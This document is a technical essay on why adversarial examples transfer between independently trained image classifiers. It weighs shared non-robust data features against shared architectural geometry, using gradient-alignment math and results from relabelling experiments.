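# Why independently trained classifiers share adversarial directions: common brittle features or common geometry

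## Gradient alignment and its two proposed causes

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, bounded amount so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although a person would not. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks for image classification make such errors, and that a second network often misclassifies the same altered picture, even if it has a different design or was trained on different images. An attacker with no access to a company's classifier can therefore train a substitute, use it to compute a perturbation, and send the altered picture to the company's system.

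It is fairly clear that two networks share adversarial directions because the pixel changes that most affect their outputs on a given picture partly overlap. The cause of this overlap is disputed. One explanation is that both networks have learned the same patterns in the data, which predict the label well but which a tiny change can erase. The other is that networks with similar designs and training develop similar sensitivities, whether or not those sensitivities are related to the label.

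### Attacks and transfer

Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the model gives the correct label y of a picture x a low probability. An attack changes the picture instead of the weights. The input gradient, the derivative of L with respect to x, has one entry per pixel value and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step along this gradient or along the signs of its entries, moves the picture back into the allowed region if it has left, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The allowed region is usually a ball around the original picture. An L∞ bound limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε, while an L2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to at most ε. For example, Nakkiran (2019) took ten steps of 2/255 under an L∞ bound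 of 8/255 in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label, and any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack fixes a wrong class t in advance and lowers L(x, t), so it succeeds only if the model returns t. The attacker computes the perturbation on the source model and then tries it on the target model. (The term "target model" is unrelated to the class chosen in a targeted attack.) A perturbation transfers if it also fools the target model, and targeted transfer means that the target model also returns t.

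Targeted transfer is much harder to achieve than untargeted transfer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues attacked five networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using 100 pictures that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations from one network cut another's accuracy to between 5% and 39%. Targeted ones produced the chosen class on another network at most 4% of the time. Targeted transfer rates are higher on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures in ten classes. Nakkiran's targeted PGD attacks on one ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, produced the chosen class on a freshly trained ResNet-18 more than half the time.

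Untargeted transfer is also weaker evidence of a shared direction, because a large enough perturbation damages any classifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, raise this objection to the common practice of testing at an L∞ bound of 16/255. In their tests, PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary ImageNet networks 6.2% of the time at that bound and 2.8% of the time at 4/255, and it never made them predict the chosen class. Liu and colleagues used larger perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. But random noise of about that size left the networks between 67% and 86% accurate, so most of the damage in their experiment came from the direction of the perturbation. When they kept the change below 2, other networks still classified at least 84% of the pictures correctly.

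### From aligned gradients to transfer

Let g_A and g_B be the input gradients of models A and B at the same picture. A small perturbation δ changes B's loss by approximately δ · g_B. An attacker who takes a step of length e along A's gradient sets δ = e g_A/‖g_A‖, which gives

ΔL_B ≈ e (g_A · g_B)/‖g_A‖ = e ‖g_B‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and drew out what the cosine means. With full access to B the attacker would step along g_B itself and gain e‖g_B‖. The cosine is thus the fraction of that gain which survives when the attacker has only A. At a cosine of 0.3 a step computed on A does three tenths of the damage of a step computed on B; at zero it does none, to first order; and a negative cosine means that the step makes B more confident in the right answer.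 Under an L∞ bound the best step is e times the signs of g_A, so the relevant quantity is how well those signs match g_B, but the reasoning is the same. Gradient alignment, in what follows, means a positive cosine well above what random directions would give.

The formula also contains the length of B's gradient. A target model with a steep loss is easier to fool from any source, so a difference in transfer rates between two target models need not reflect a difference in alignment. The formula also describes only one small step, whereas PGD travels some distance and the gradients change direction along the way. *FlyHack* (2026) found that the group of models with the higher mean cosine could have the higher or lower transfer rate, depending on how the perturbations were scaled. It compared 50 models of the fly's visual system, all with one architecture and one training objective, with six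 ordinary convolutional networks. The mean cosine was 0.14 among the fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. Perturbations scaled to the minimum that fooled their own source transferred 15% of the time among the fly models and 29% of the time between the convolutional networks. With one fixed bound for all sources, the rates were 61% and 50%.

Even so, deliberately changing the alignment changes transfer substantially. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a test on 16 pairs of LeNets, small networks for reading handwritten digits. Eight pairs were trained to have parallel input derivatives and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and about 17% for the perpendicular pairs. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*,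 Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) penalised positive cosines between the members' gradients in five-network ensembles, reasoning that an attack must fool several members at once. For ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a transferred ten-step gradient attack from 8.6% to 67.7%. Under the most damaging attack they tried at the same size, accuracy was still 50.0%. Accuracy on unmodified pictures fell from 88.9% to 84.0%. These experiments are good evidence that alignment drives transfer, but because they impose or remove alignment through training, they don't explain why networks align when they aren't trained to.

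### What chance can and cannot produce

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a classifier's input gradient has 3,072 entries. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a uniformly random one has mean zero and variance 1/d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal averages. For d = 3,072, the standard deviation is 1/√3072, or about 0.018. A cosine of 0.3 is more than 16 standard deviations from zero, and the probability of drawing one that large is below e^(−d × 0.3²/2), or roughly 10⁻⁶⁰.

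In larger spaces, even a tiny cosine can be far above chance. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of 0.01 to 0.04 between the gradients of their ImageNet networks and described the gradients as almost orthogonal. For a typical ImageNet input of 224 × 224 pixels, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.0026. A cosine of 0.04 is about 15 standard deviations above zero for a single picture, and they averaged over 100 pictures, so chance cannot explain it. But a gain of 4% of the full effect per step is too small to explain the transfer they saw. They pointed instead to the networks' decision boundaries, which lined up well at longer distances from the picture.

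Real gradients are not uniformly random. A convolutional network's gradient tends to concentrate in certain spatial patterns. If two gradients lie in the same k dimensions and are otherwise unrelated, the standard deviation of their cosine grows to about 1/√k, but the average stays at zero. Sharing dimensions therefore can't by itself explain a mean cosine of 0.3 over many pictures. Something must also make the two gradients agree in sign.

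Suppose two runs of one training procedure, with independent random seeds, produce unit gradients u_A and u_B at the same picture. Their expected cosine is then E[u_A] · E[u_B] = ‖E[u]‖², the squared length of the average unit gradient. So the gradients align on average exactly when the procedure favors a direction at that picture that doesn't cancel out across seeds. An expected cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an average gradient of length about 0.55. The expected cosine can't be negative, so the −0.08 in *FlyHack*, from three pairs of convolutional networks, probably reflects noise and no stable alignment.

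Anyone who calls the alignment a coincidence must therefore mean that it has a common cause in architecture or training that is unrelated to the label, not that it arose by chance.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms used in the rival explanation. For two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, it defines a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data.

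- A feature is useful if E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, that is, if it correlates with the correct label.
- It is robustly useful if E[min y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum runs over all allowed perturbations δ. The correlation survives the worst the attacker can do to each picture.
- A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but meets the robustness condition for no γ ≥ 0. A small perturbation can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

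In a simple example, each picture has two pixel values, x₁ and x₂. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, a cat's x₁ falls to 0.9 at worst, so this feature is robust. The second is 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. Scaled to variance one, it becomes 20x₂, which is also 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and predicts the label just as well. But a change of 0.1 in x₂ changes 20x₂ by 2, enough to turn a cat's 1 into −1. A classifier that answers "cat" when x₁ + 20x₂ is positive and "dog" otherwise makes no mistakes on unmodified pictures. On an attacked cat, the sum can fall to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the classifier answers "dog". Standard training rewards only correlation with the label, so it does not penalize this classifier for relying on x₂.

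The example also produces gradient alignment. The classifier's score has the gradient (1, 20). A second model that gives the brittle feature half the weight has the gradient (1, 10), and the cosine between them is 0.999. A feature that varies little in the data needs a steep slope to be useful, and steep slopes dominate the gradient. Two models can therefore differ considerably in how much they rely on x₂ and still have nearly the same adversarial direction.

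Nakkiran objects that the formal definition is vacuous. To see why, suppose a third pixel value, x₃, is zero in every natural picture. The feature x₁ + 20x₃ then equals x₁ on all the data and is perfectly useful, but changing each value by 0.1 can take a cat from 1 to −1.1. The definition therefore counts it as a useful, non-robust feature, although its brittle part carries no information about cats or dogs. One can do the same to any robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions admit such mixtures but argue that their experiments rule them out. The definition alone does not settle whether a network's brittleness resembles x₂ or x₃.

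### Two worlds and two accounts

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to Nakkiran and other commentators, describe that difference as one between two worlds. In World 1, a classifier gives a large weight to a quantity that does not help it classify natural pictures, and the attacker exploits this by changing that quantity slightly. This brittleness is a bug, and better training might remove it. In World 2, the attacker flips a feature that does help, so removing the brittleness means giving up a real signal. The value x₃ belongs to World 1 and x₂ to World 2. From the perturbations alone, a new model could learn something true about cats and dogs in World 2 but not in World 1. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training on pictures perturbed towards a wrong class and labelled with that class. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that World 1 cannot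 be the full explanation, while Nakkiran, who constructed World 1 perturbations, concludes that "we are in both".

Worlds 1 and 2 describe the brittleness of a single model, so explaining why two models share it takes a further step. World 1 brittleness produces no alignment if it varies from seed to seed. For example, if the weight on x₃ is equally likely to be positive or negative in each model, the average cosine along x₃ is zero. World 2 brittleness produces little alignment if the data contain so many useful features that each model learns different ones.

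The shared-feature account holds that models' gradients align because the models learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these features belong to the data distribution, so classifiers trained on independent samples from it are likely to use similar ones, and a perturbation that flips a feature for one model flips it for the others. This account readily explains why adversarial examples transfer across architectures. It also explains why a targeted attack can produce the same wrong class on two models, because the perturbation contains some of what both treat as evidence for that class.

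According to the geometric account, models align because they share an architecture, an initialisation or a course of training, whether or not the shared direction predicts the label. This account has to explain why their gradients agree in sign, and a shared architecture can produce that agreement. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole picture. If the filter detects a faint texture that predicts "cat" in the centre, the network will also respond to that texture in a corner, where it predicts nothing, and every network with that design will respond with the same sign. Part of the shared gradient is then a by-product of weight sharing. The relevant geometry is that of the function from pixels to outputs, so the networks' hidden layers need not be similar. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) illustrates this with two networks that compute the same function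 through different internal representations, so every attack on the input transfers perfectly between them.

Some transfer results favour the geometric account. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related designs after standard training, for example from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 and from a small vision transformer to a larger one. Other results show that a shared design is not enough to ensure transfer. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations from VGG-16, an older and simpler network, fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than perturbations from two other ResNets, even though the ResNets' gradients were somewhat better aligned with each other than with VGG-16's. Wang and colleagues paired an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially, on perturbed images. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD attacks transferred 0.4% of the time from the ordinary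 network to the adversarially trained one and 5.6% of the time in the other direction.

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one ingredient for one of the two models, or for both.

| Change | Shared-feature account | Geometric account |
|---|---|---|
| Data: new pictures from the same distribution | Alignment stays, because the same features predict the label | Alignment stays, because architecture and training are the same |
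| Data: brittle patterns stop predicting the label | Alignment along those patterns disappears | Alignment stays |
| Architecture: another kind of network, same data | Alignment stays wherever the new network can learn the same features | Alignment falls, and falls further the less the designs have in common |
| Initialisation: new random starting weights | Alignment stays | Alignment falls if common starting weights caused it, and otherwise stays |
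| Learning objective: same pictures, different task | Alignment falls, because different features become useful | Alignment largely stays |

Experiments can distinguish the two accounts more clearly by changing either which features of the data predict the label or the networks themselves, but not both. Using new images from the same distribution does not distinguish them, but it does test whether both models have overfitted the same training examples. Changing the starting weights is less useful than it may seem, because independently trained models usually start from different weights already.

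Both accounts can be partly true, even for a single pair of models and a single image. We can split each unit gradient into a part that lies along directions that predict the label and a perpendicular remainder. The cosine between the two models' gradients is then the sum of two dot products, one between the predictive parts and one between the remainders, so a cosine of 0.3 could be 0.2 from the features and 0.1 from the geometry. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) suggests that the balance may depend on the attack. A shared backbone, the main body of the network, mattered more to transfer for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study measured transfer, not gradients, so applying its results to gradient alignment is an inference.

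Each cause can also act through the other. Engstrom and colleagues allow that only certain architectures may be able to learn the features behind adversarial examples. Changing the architecture would then remove the alignment even though the shared direction was predictive. Conversely, networks that represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition) may arrange those features according to correlations in the data, in which case the geometry comes from the data. Changing only the architecture or only the data can therefore mislead, and the more direct test is whether the adversarial direction predicts the label on unperturbed images.

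## Training on adversarial images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues ran this test by training networks on perturbed pictures alone and then measuring how well they recognised unmodified ones.

### The procedure

They first trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, in the standard way on the original pictures. For each training picture x with correct label y, they chose a class t and used targeted PGD to perturb x so that the ResNet-50 would classify it as t. They stored the perturbed picture with the label t instead of y. They then trained a new network on these pairs and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test set, which has unmodified pictures and correct labels.

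The perturbations were so small that, to a person, the new training set looks like the old one with the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, their Euclidean length was at most 0.5. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each one by about 2.3/255. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", the limit was 3. The attack took 100 steps of length 0.1 on both datasets. It could reach the CIFAR-10 limit in five steps, and it used the rest to search within that limit for the changes that made the ResNet-50 most confident in t.

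### Random and fixed targets

Ilyas and colleagues chose the target class t in two ways. In the random version, every class is equally likely to be t, including the correct one, so about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures keep their label. What a person sees in a picture then gives no information about its label. In the fixed-rule version, each class takes the label of the next class in the list, and the last takes the label of the first, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". What a person sees now predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learns this association will give wrong answers on the test set.

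The earlier example with cats and dogs shows the difference exactly. Cats (y = 1) have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.05, dogs (y = −1) have the opposite values, and x₃ is zero in every natural picture. An attack towards t on a model that gives all three values a positive weight adds 0.1t to each, so the perturbed picture has x₁ = y + 0.1t, 20x₂ = y + 2t and 20x₃ = 2t. The table gives the average product of each feature with the label, which is positive when the feature points towards the label and negative when it points away.

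| Pictures and labels | x₁ (robust) | 20x₂ (useful, brittle) | 20x₃ (useless, brittle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed, random t | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Perturbed, fixed rule (t = −y) | −0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Unmodified, correct label y | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A new model trained on either version can fit the labels by using x₂ or x₃. If it uses x₂, it will also classify unmodified pictures correctly, but if it uses x₃, it will do no better than chance on them, because x₃ doesn't indicate the class of an unmodified picture.

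The two versions differ in the robust feature, x₁. With random targets, the attack leaves a faint trace of the label in x₁ (the 0.1 in the table), which a new model could learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found such a leak in the random version but not in the fixed-rule version. Under the fixed rule, a model that relies on x₁ learns the reverse of its true relation to the label and misclassifies every unmodified picture. Good test accuracy is therefore harder to achieve under the fixed rule and is better evidence that brittle patterns predict the label.

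### Accuracy on unmodified pictures

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed-rule targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing evenly among the classes | 10% | 11.1% |

The new networks learned a good deal about real pictures from both versions. The 43.7% is more impressive than a comparison with 10% suggests, because a network that relied on the visible content would score close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues showed this with a control in which they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. Such a network's predictions hardly change under perturbations of this size, so the pictures gained little brittle evidence for t. Networks trained on these pictures scored 5.8% with the fixed rule and 25.2% with random targets.

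The chance level for Restricted ImageNet is harder to judge because its nine classes are very unequal. "Dog" covers 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes, so if the test pictures are spread evenly over these, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, not far below 64.4%. However, the fixed-rule training data do not favour that answer. With the classes numbered in the order in which Ilyas and colleagues list them, the rule relabels dogs as "cats", and only the insects, about a tenth of the pictures, become "dogs". A network that always gave the most common training label would answer "cat" and score about 2.5%. The classes other than "dog" also make up only 42% of the pictures, so a network with 64.4% accuracy must have recognised at least 39% of the dogs. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because the classes are equal in size.

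Researchers have tuned networks on the CIFAR-10 test set for years, which might explain some of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues therefore repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a newer and slightly different set of pictures. The network trained on fixed-rule data scored 44%, and the one trained on random targets scored 55%. Both scores were higher than expected from the usual drop in accuracy between the two test sets.

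These results are strong evidence that ordinary PGD perturbations contain patterns that predict the label in unmodified images, not just useless directions like x₃ or accidents of the training sample.

These results are less decisive about mixtures such as x₁ + 20x₃, the kind of feature that makes the formal definition too generous. Engstrom and colleagues argue that the fixed-rule result excludes such mixtures, because the attack flips only the useless part, so a new classifier would associate the useful part with the wrong label (the −0.9 under x₁ in the table). But this assumes that the new network can weight x₁ and x₃ separately. If its architecture ties them together, it learns the mixture as a unit. The mixture equals −0.9t + 2t = 1.1t, which points towards the training label, and a network that learns it will classify unmodified pictures correctly.

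Convolutional networks do tie some quantities together, because they apply the same filters across the whole picture. Consider again the faint texture that predicts "cat" in the centre of a picture and nothing in a corner. If a perturbation adds this texture to a corner, a new convolutional network trained on the perturbed images can learn to use the filter that detects it, and will then recognise real cats by the texture in the centre. The texture is a real pattern in the data, but the network learned it from a place where it predicts nothing. When the attacked network and the new one are both convolutional, some of the new network's accuracy could therefore depend on their shared design.

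### Which association the networks preferred

In the fixed-rule data, the visible content and the brittle patterns both predict t, so a network can use either to fit the labels. On an unmodified picture of a cat, the brittle patterns predict "cat", but the visible content predicts "deer" under the rule the network has learned. To see which has more effect on the network's predictions, Ilyas and colleagues scored the same CIFAR-10 network a second time, with the fixed rule applied to the test labels too.

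| Network that produced the perturbations | Answers matching the correct label | Answers matching the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial training | 5.8% | 65.5% |

When the perturbations came from the standard network, the new network's answers matched the brittle patterns 2.7 times as often as the visible content. In the other 40% of cases, its answers matched neither. Engstrom and colleagues use this result against the suggestion that PGD adds only a little brittle evidence as a side effect. They argue that the network would then still have relied mainly on the visible content.

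The comparison may overstate how much networks rely on brittle patterns in ordinary training. PGD strengthens these patterns as much as the perturbation limit allows, perhaps well beyond their strength in natural images, while barely changing the visible content. In the original training data, both appear at their natural strength.

### Removing brittle patterns from the data

Ilyas and colleagues also built datasets by matching a network's internal values. For each picture x with label y, they altered another training picture, chosen at random, until it produced nearly the same values as x in the network's last hidden layer, then labeled it y. Only the features this network uses should still predict the label, because the starting picture was chosen without regard to y.

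Matching with a standard network produced altered pictures that mostly resembled the unrelated starting pictures. A new network trained on them classified 87.7% of unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none under an attack of Euclidean length 0.5. When the matching used an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the resulting pictures scored 85.4% on unmodified pictures, 48.2% under attacks of length 0.25 and 21.9% under attacks of length 0.5. A network with standard training on the original pictures scored 4.5% and 0% under the same two attacks.

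The new networks all had standard training, so the difference in robustness came from the data. This result is hard to explain if architecture and training alone determine how sensitive a network is. Ilyas and colleagues measured accuracy under attack but did not compare the input gradients of independently trained networks, so the result does not yet answer the question about alignment.

Altering the data did not remove all the brittle patterns either. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report that a ResNet-50 trained on such data kept 42.2% accuracy under an L∞ attack of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Most successful attacks on the first network at 8/255 also strongly affected other networks trained in the same way. The researchers concluded that standard training had recovered brittle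 patterns from the supposedly robust pictures.

### Replications and extensions

Crawford and colleagues also repeated the main experiment on CIFAR-10. Their networks scored 62.0% with random targets, close to the original 63.3%, and 33.4% with the fixed rule, about ten points below the original 43.7%. The fixed-rule figure seems to depend more on the details of the attack and training, but it is still far above what a network could achieve from the visible content alone.

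They then asked how many adversarial examples use such patterns. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seeds, and measured how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the output as much as replacing the picture with an unmodified one from the target class typically does. A score near 0 means it barely changed the output. Among successful targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, 64.3% scored below 0.1 at an L∞ bound of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Many of the smallest perturbations therefore exploit something peculiar to one network, while almost all of the largest also affect the others.

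Crawford and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the attack has manipulated features of the data. This interpretation assumes an answer to the question of why gradients align. A direction that doesn't help predict the label would also produce a high score if all five networks shared it because of their common design. As evidence, Crawford and colleagues report that relabelled training fails, with accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, when they build the perturbations not to affect the other networks. This shows that a new network learns very little from perturbations that don't transfer, but leaves open whether everything that does transfer predicts the label.

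The relabelling result also holds for images unlike those in CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tests it on five sets of small medical images, with random targets and an L∞ bound of 4/255. The results are given as balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network trained on the relabelled images reached 59.2%, compared with 88.6% after training on the original data and 11% by chance. On PneumoniaMNIST it reached 81.6%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy on the other three sets was also well above chance.

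Mouton and colleagues then tested the networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted versions of the test pictures. Except on PneumoniaMNIST, the networks trained on relabelled data scored only slightly above chance. The brittle patterns seem to be real regularities that hold only when the pictures are made and processed in much the same way. Because the researchers used only random targets, leaked robust features may account for some of their accuracies. Their results broaden the evidence that perturbations contain predictive patterns, but they used a single architecture, so they did not test whether different architectures share those patterns.

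In a further extension, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that brittle features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. In its experiments, a classifier that could learn only from brittle features still scored well above chance on test pictures in which only robust features were useful. If this is right, the shared-feature account has a simple explanation for why separately trained networks would agree on the brittle patterns. These would be by-products of visible patterns that every accurate network has to learn.

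### From predictive patterns to transfer

A network that can learn a pattern from relabelled data may not learn it from the original data. The relabelled set makes the new network learn whatever features the ResNet-50 responded to. A network trained on the original pictures can classify them by other features, and if it does, the perturbation may not fool it. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, goes further and treats the whole result as a special case of a network learning from another model's errors.

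The experiment also doesn't measure how much of a perturbation is predictive. Suppose that, in each of two networks, a fraction s of the squared length of the unit gradient lies along directions that predict the label. These parts can contribute at most s to the cosine between the gradients. If s is 0.05, shared features explain at most 0.05 of a cosine of 0.3, and the other 0.25 must have another cause. The relabelling results make it very unlikely that s is zero, but it could still be small, because CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training pictures per label and a new network can learn even a faint pattern that recurs in most of them.

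To test the link between the patterns and transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule data made with the ResNet-50 and measured their accuracy on unmodified test pictures. They also trained a standard network of each architecture on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it. If the accounts of the data and of transfer are both right, architectures that learn more from the ResNet-50's perturbations should also be easier to fool with them.

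They did find that architectures with higher accuracy also had higher transfer rates. They repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, as Nakkiran had suggested, and found the same pattern, so the general fragility of some architectures is unlikely to explain it.

With only five points, a linear correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to reach the usual 5% significance level. The points are also not independent, because a single ResNet-50 produced all the perturbations and any peculiarity of that model would affect all five points.

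The plot shows transfer rates rather than the cosines between networks' gradients. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that attacks from one network to another often succeed at a different rate from attacks in the opposite direction, especially when the architectures differ. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so something other than alignment must cause this difference, and it could also raise or lower points in the plot.

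### Closeness to the source network

The more serious problem is that similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both quantities. Suppose each perturbation has a part that predicts the label and a part that doesn't. A network built much like the ResNet-50 is sensitive to both, and the part that doesn't predict the label may be the main reason the perturbation fools it. When trained on the relabelled pictures, the same architecture also learns the predictive part easily, because its layers tend to respond to the same patterns as those of the ResNet-50, so it scores well on unmodified pictures. A network with a very different design scores lower on both measures. The two quantities would then rise together across the five points even if the predictive patterns contributed little to transfer.

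Good evidence supports the first half of this explanation, that attacks transfer better between similar designs. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* compared pairs of ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks. Iterative gradient attacks between two VGG networks succeeded more than 90% of the time, nearly twice as often as attacks from the other architectures. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (2021) starts from the same tendency and searches for unusual architectures to reduce transfer. According to earlier work cited in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), attacks on similar architectures also produce similar perturbations.

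Similarity of design is not a complete explanation, though. It does not always increase transfer, as Liu and colleagues showed with VGG-16. It also cannot by itself raise accuracy on unmodified pictures above chance, because the new network must learn something that predicts the label. The plot is therefore compatible with the shared-feature account, but it would look much the same if shared features caused only a small part of the alignment.

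Engstrom and colleagues added a point for Nakkiran's dataset, whose perturbations were built not to transfer. It fell close to the same trend line, with little transfer and little learning. The perturbations changed but the design of the networks did not, so similarity to the ResNet-50 cannot explain the drop. But an attack that avoids transfer has to avoid every direction the networks share, whether or not that direction predicts the label. The new point therefore strengthens the evidence that transfer and learning are linked, but it does not show how much of what the networks share predicts the label.

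A better version of the plot would use random targets and record each architecture's accuracy on new perturbed pictures labelled t and on unmodified pictures with correct labels. Closeness to the ResNet-50 should raise accuracy on the perturbed pictures whether or not the shared patterns are useful. Only useful patterns, including any leaked robust ones, can raise accuracy on the unmodified pictures above chance. Closeness would be a much less plausible explanation if architectures with equal accuracy on the perturbed pictures still differed in transfer, and the difference tracked their accuracy on the unmodified pictures.

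## Whether leaked robust features or distillation explain the result

Two other explanations for these accuracies would give brittle patterns a smaller role. The new networks may have learned from traces of robust features that the attack left in the pictures, or they may have copied the ResNet-50. Nearly every perturbed picture has the label that the ResNet-50 gives it, so a network that fits enough of these labels might also imitate the ResNet-50 on unmodified pictures.

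### Leaked robust features

Goh tested for leakage using features whose worst-case change under perturbation can be calculated exactly. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 computes ten scores, one per class, each a weighted sum wᵢ · x of the pixel values. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε can lower such a score by at most ε‖wᵢ‖. Goh took the ten scores of a robust linear classifier and checked that perturbations of length 0.25 could not make their correlation with the label negative. Goh then gave a second linear classifier only these ten scores as input. It classified 23.5% of the unmodified test pictures correctly after training on the random-target pictures, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule pictures, which is less than the 10% expected from guessing.

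The 23.5% should be compared with 63.3%, which Ilyas and colleagues report for random targets on CIFAR-10, because the linear features also came from CIFAR-10. Goh compares it with 88%, which is close to two of their other results, 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet and 87.7% from a matching experiment that used a CIFAR-10 dataset built in another way. Measured from the 10% chance level, the linear classifier gained 13.5 points, about a quarter of the deep network's 53.3. This does not mean that robust features caused a quarter of the result, because brittle patterns alone might have been enough to classify the same pictures.

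Goh points out that 23.5% is a weak lower bound, since a deep network can use robust features that a linear one cannot. The control in which an adversarially trained network produced the perturbations gives a rough idea of how much higher the figure could be. The attack in that control mainly strengthened robust features, probably more than an attack on an ordinary network would, and a deep network trained on the pictures scored 25.2%. Leaked robust features may support a somewhat higher score, because 25.2% was the accuracy at the end of training, and Ilyas and colleagues observed that accuracy on unmodified pictures had been declining until then.

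Even such a faint trace can matter, because it only has to give a feature's weight the correct sign. In the example with cats and dogs, the random-target pictures have x₁ = y + 0.1t, where y is the true class and t is the random label. Because x₁ has a slight positive correlation with t, a linear classifier trained only on x₁ gives it a positive weight. Its predictions on the training pictures then follow y, so they match the labels only half the time. On unmodified pictures, where the label is y, its predictions are always right.

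The fixed rule prevents this, and with two classes the argument is exact. Suppose f is a robust feature, so that E[y f(x + δ)] is at least γ > 0 for every allowed perturbation δ. Under the fixed rule the new label is t = −y, which gives

E[t f(x + δ)] = −E[y f(x + δ)] ≤ −γ.

However the attacker chooses the perturbations, every robust feature points away from the new label.

With ten classes the protection is not quite complete. Moving each CIFAR-10 class to the next label gives five of the six animals another animal's label, and three of the four vehicles another vehicle's label. A robust feature that separates animals from vehicles therefore still helps in most cases. But a network that used only this distinction could get at most two of the ten classes right, or 20%. Reaching 43.7% requires features that separate classes within these groups, such as cats from deer. Goh's 6.81% also suggests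 that the robust features did more harm than good overall. Leakage is therefore a good reason to discount the random-target accuracy, but it does not explain the fixed-rule accuracy.

### Contaminated features

Engstrom and colleagues call mixtures such as x₁ + 20x₃, in which only the robust part is useful, "contaminated" features. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, works out how they differ from features that are brittle throughout. For a linear feature f(x) = a · x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a · x over the data, the correlation that survives an attack of Euclidean length ε is

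E[y f(x)] − ε‖a‖/s.

The first term is the feature's usefulness and the second is its fragility. Fragility is high when the pictures vary little along a, because s is then small.

Goh calculated both terms for the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10's frog and truck images. The directions with fine detail were more fragile but also less useful, so no direction was both very useful and very fragile. Goh then built features with both properties in two ways.

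One way to construct a useful but fragile feature is to add up many fragile directions, each signed to agree with the label. If 1,000 directions each have a correlation of 0.05 with the label and their noise is independent, their sum has a correlation of about 0.85. The other way is to blend a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one, which produces a contaminated feature.

The two constructions affect gradient alignment differently. In the sum, the data determine the sign of every direction, so two networks trained separately will tend to agree on all the signs. But the data don't determine the sign of the useless direction in a contaminated feature, so any agreement on it must come from design or training, as in the geometric account.

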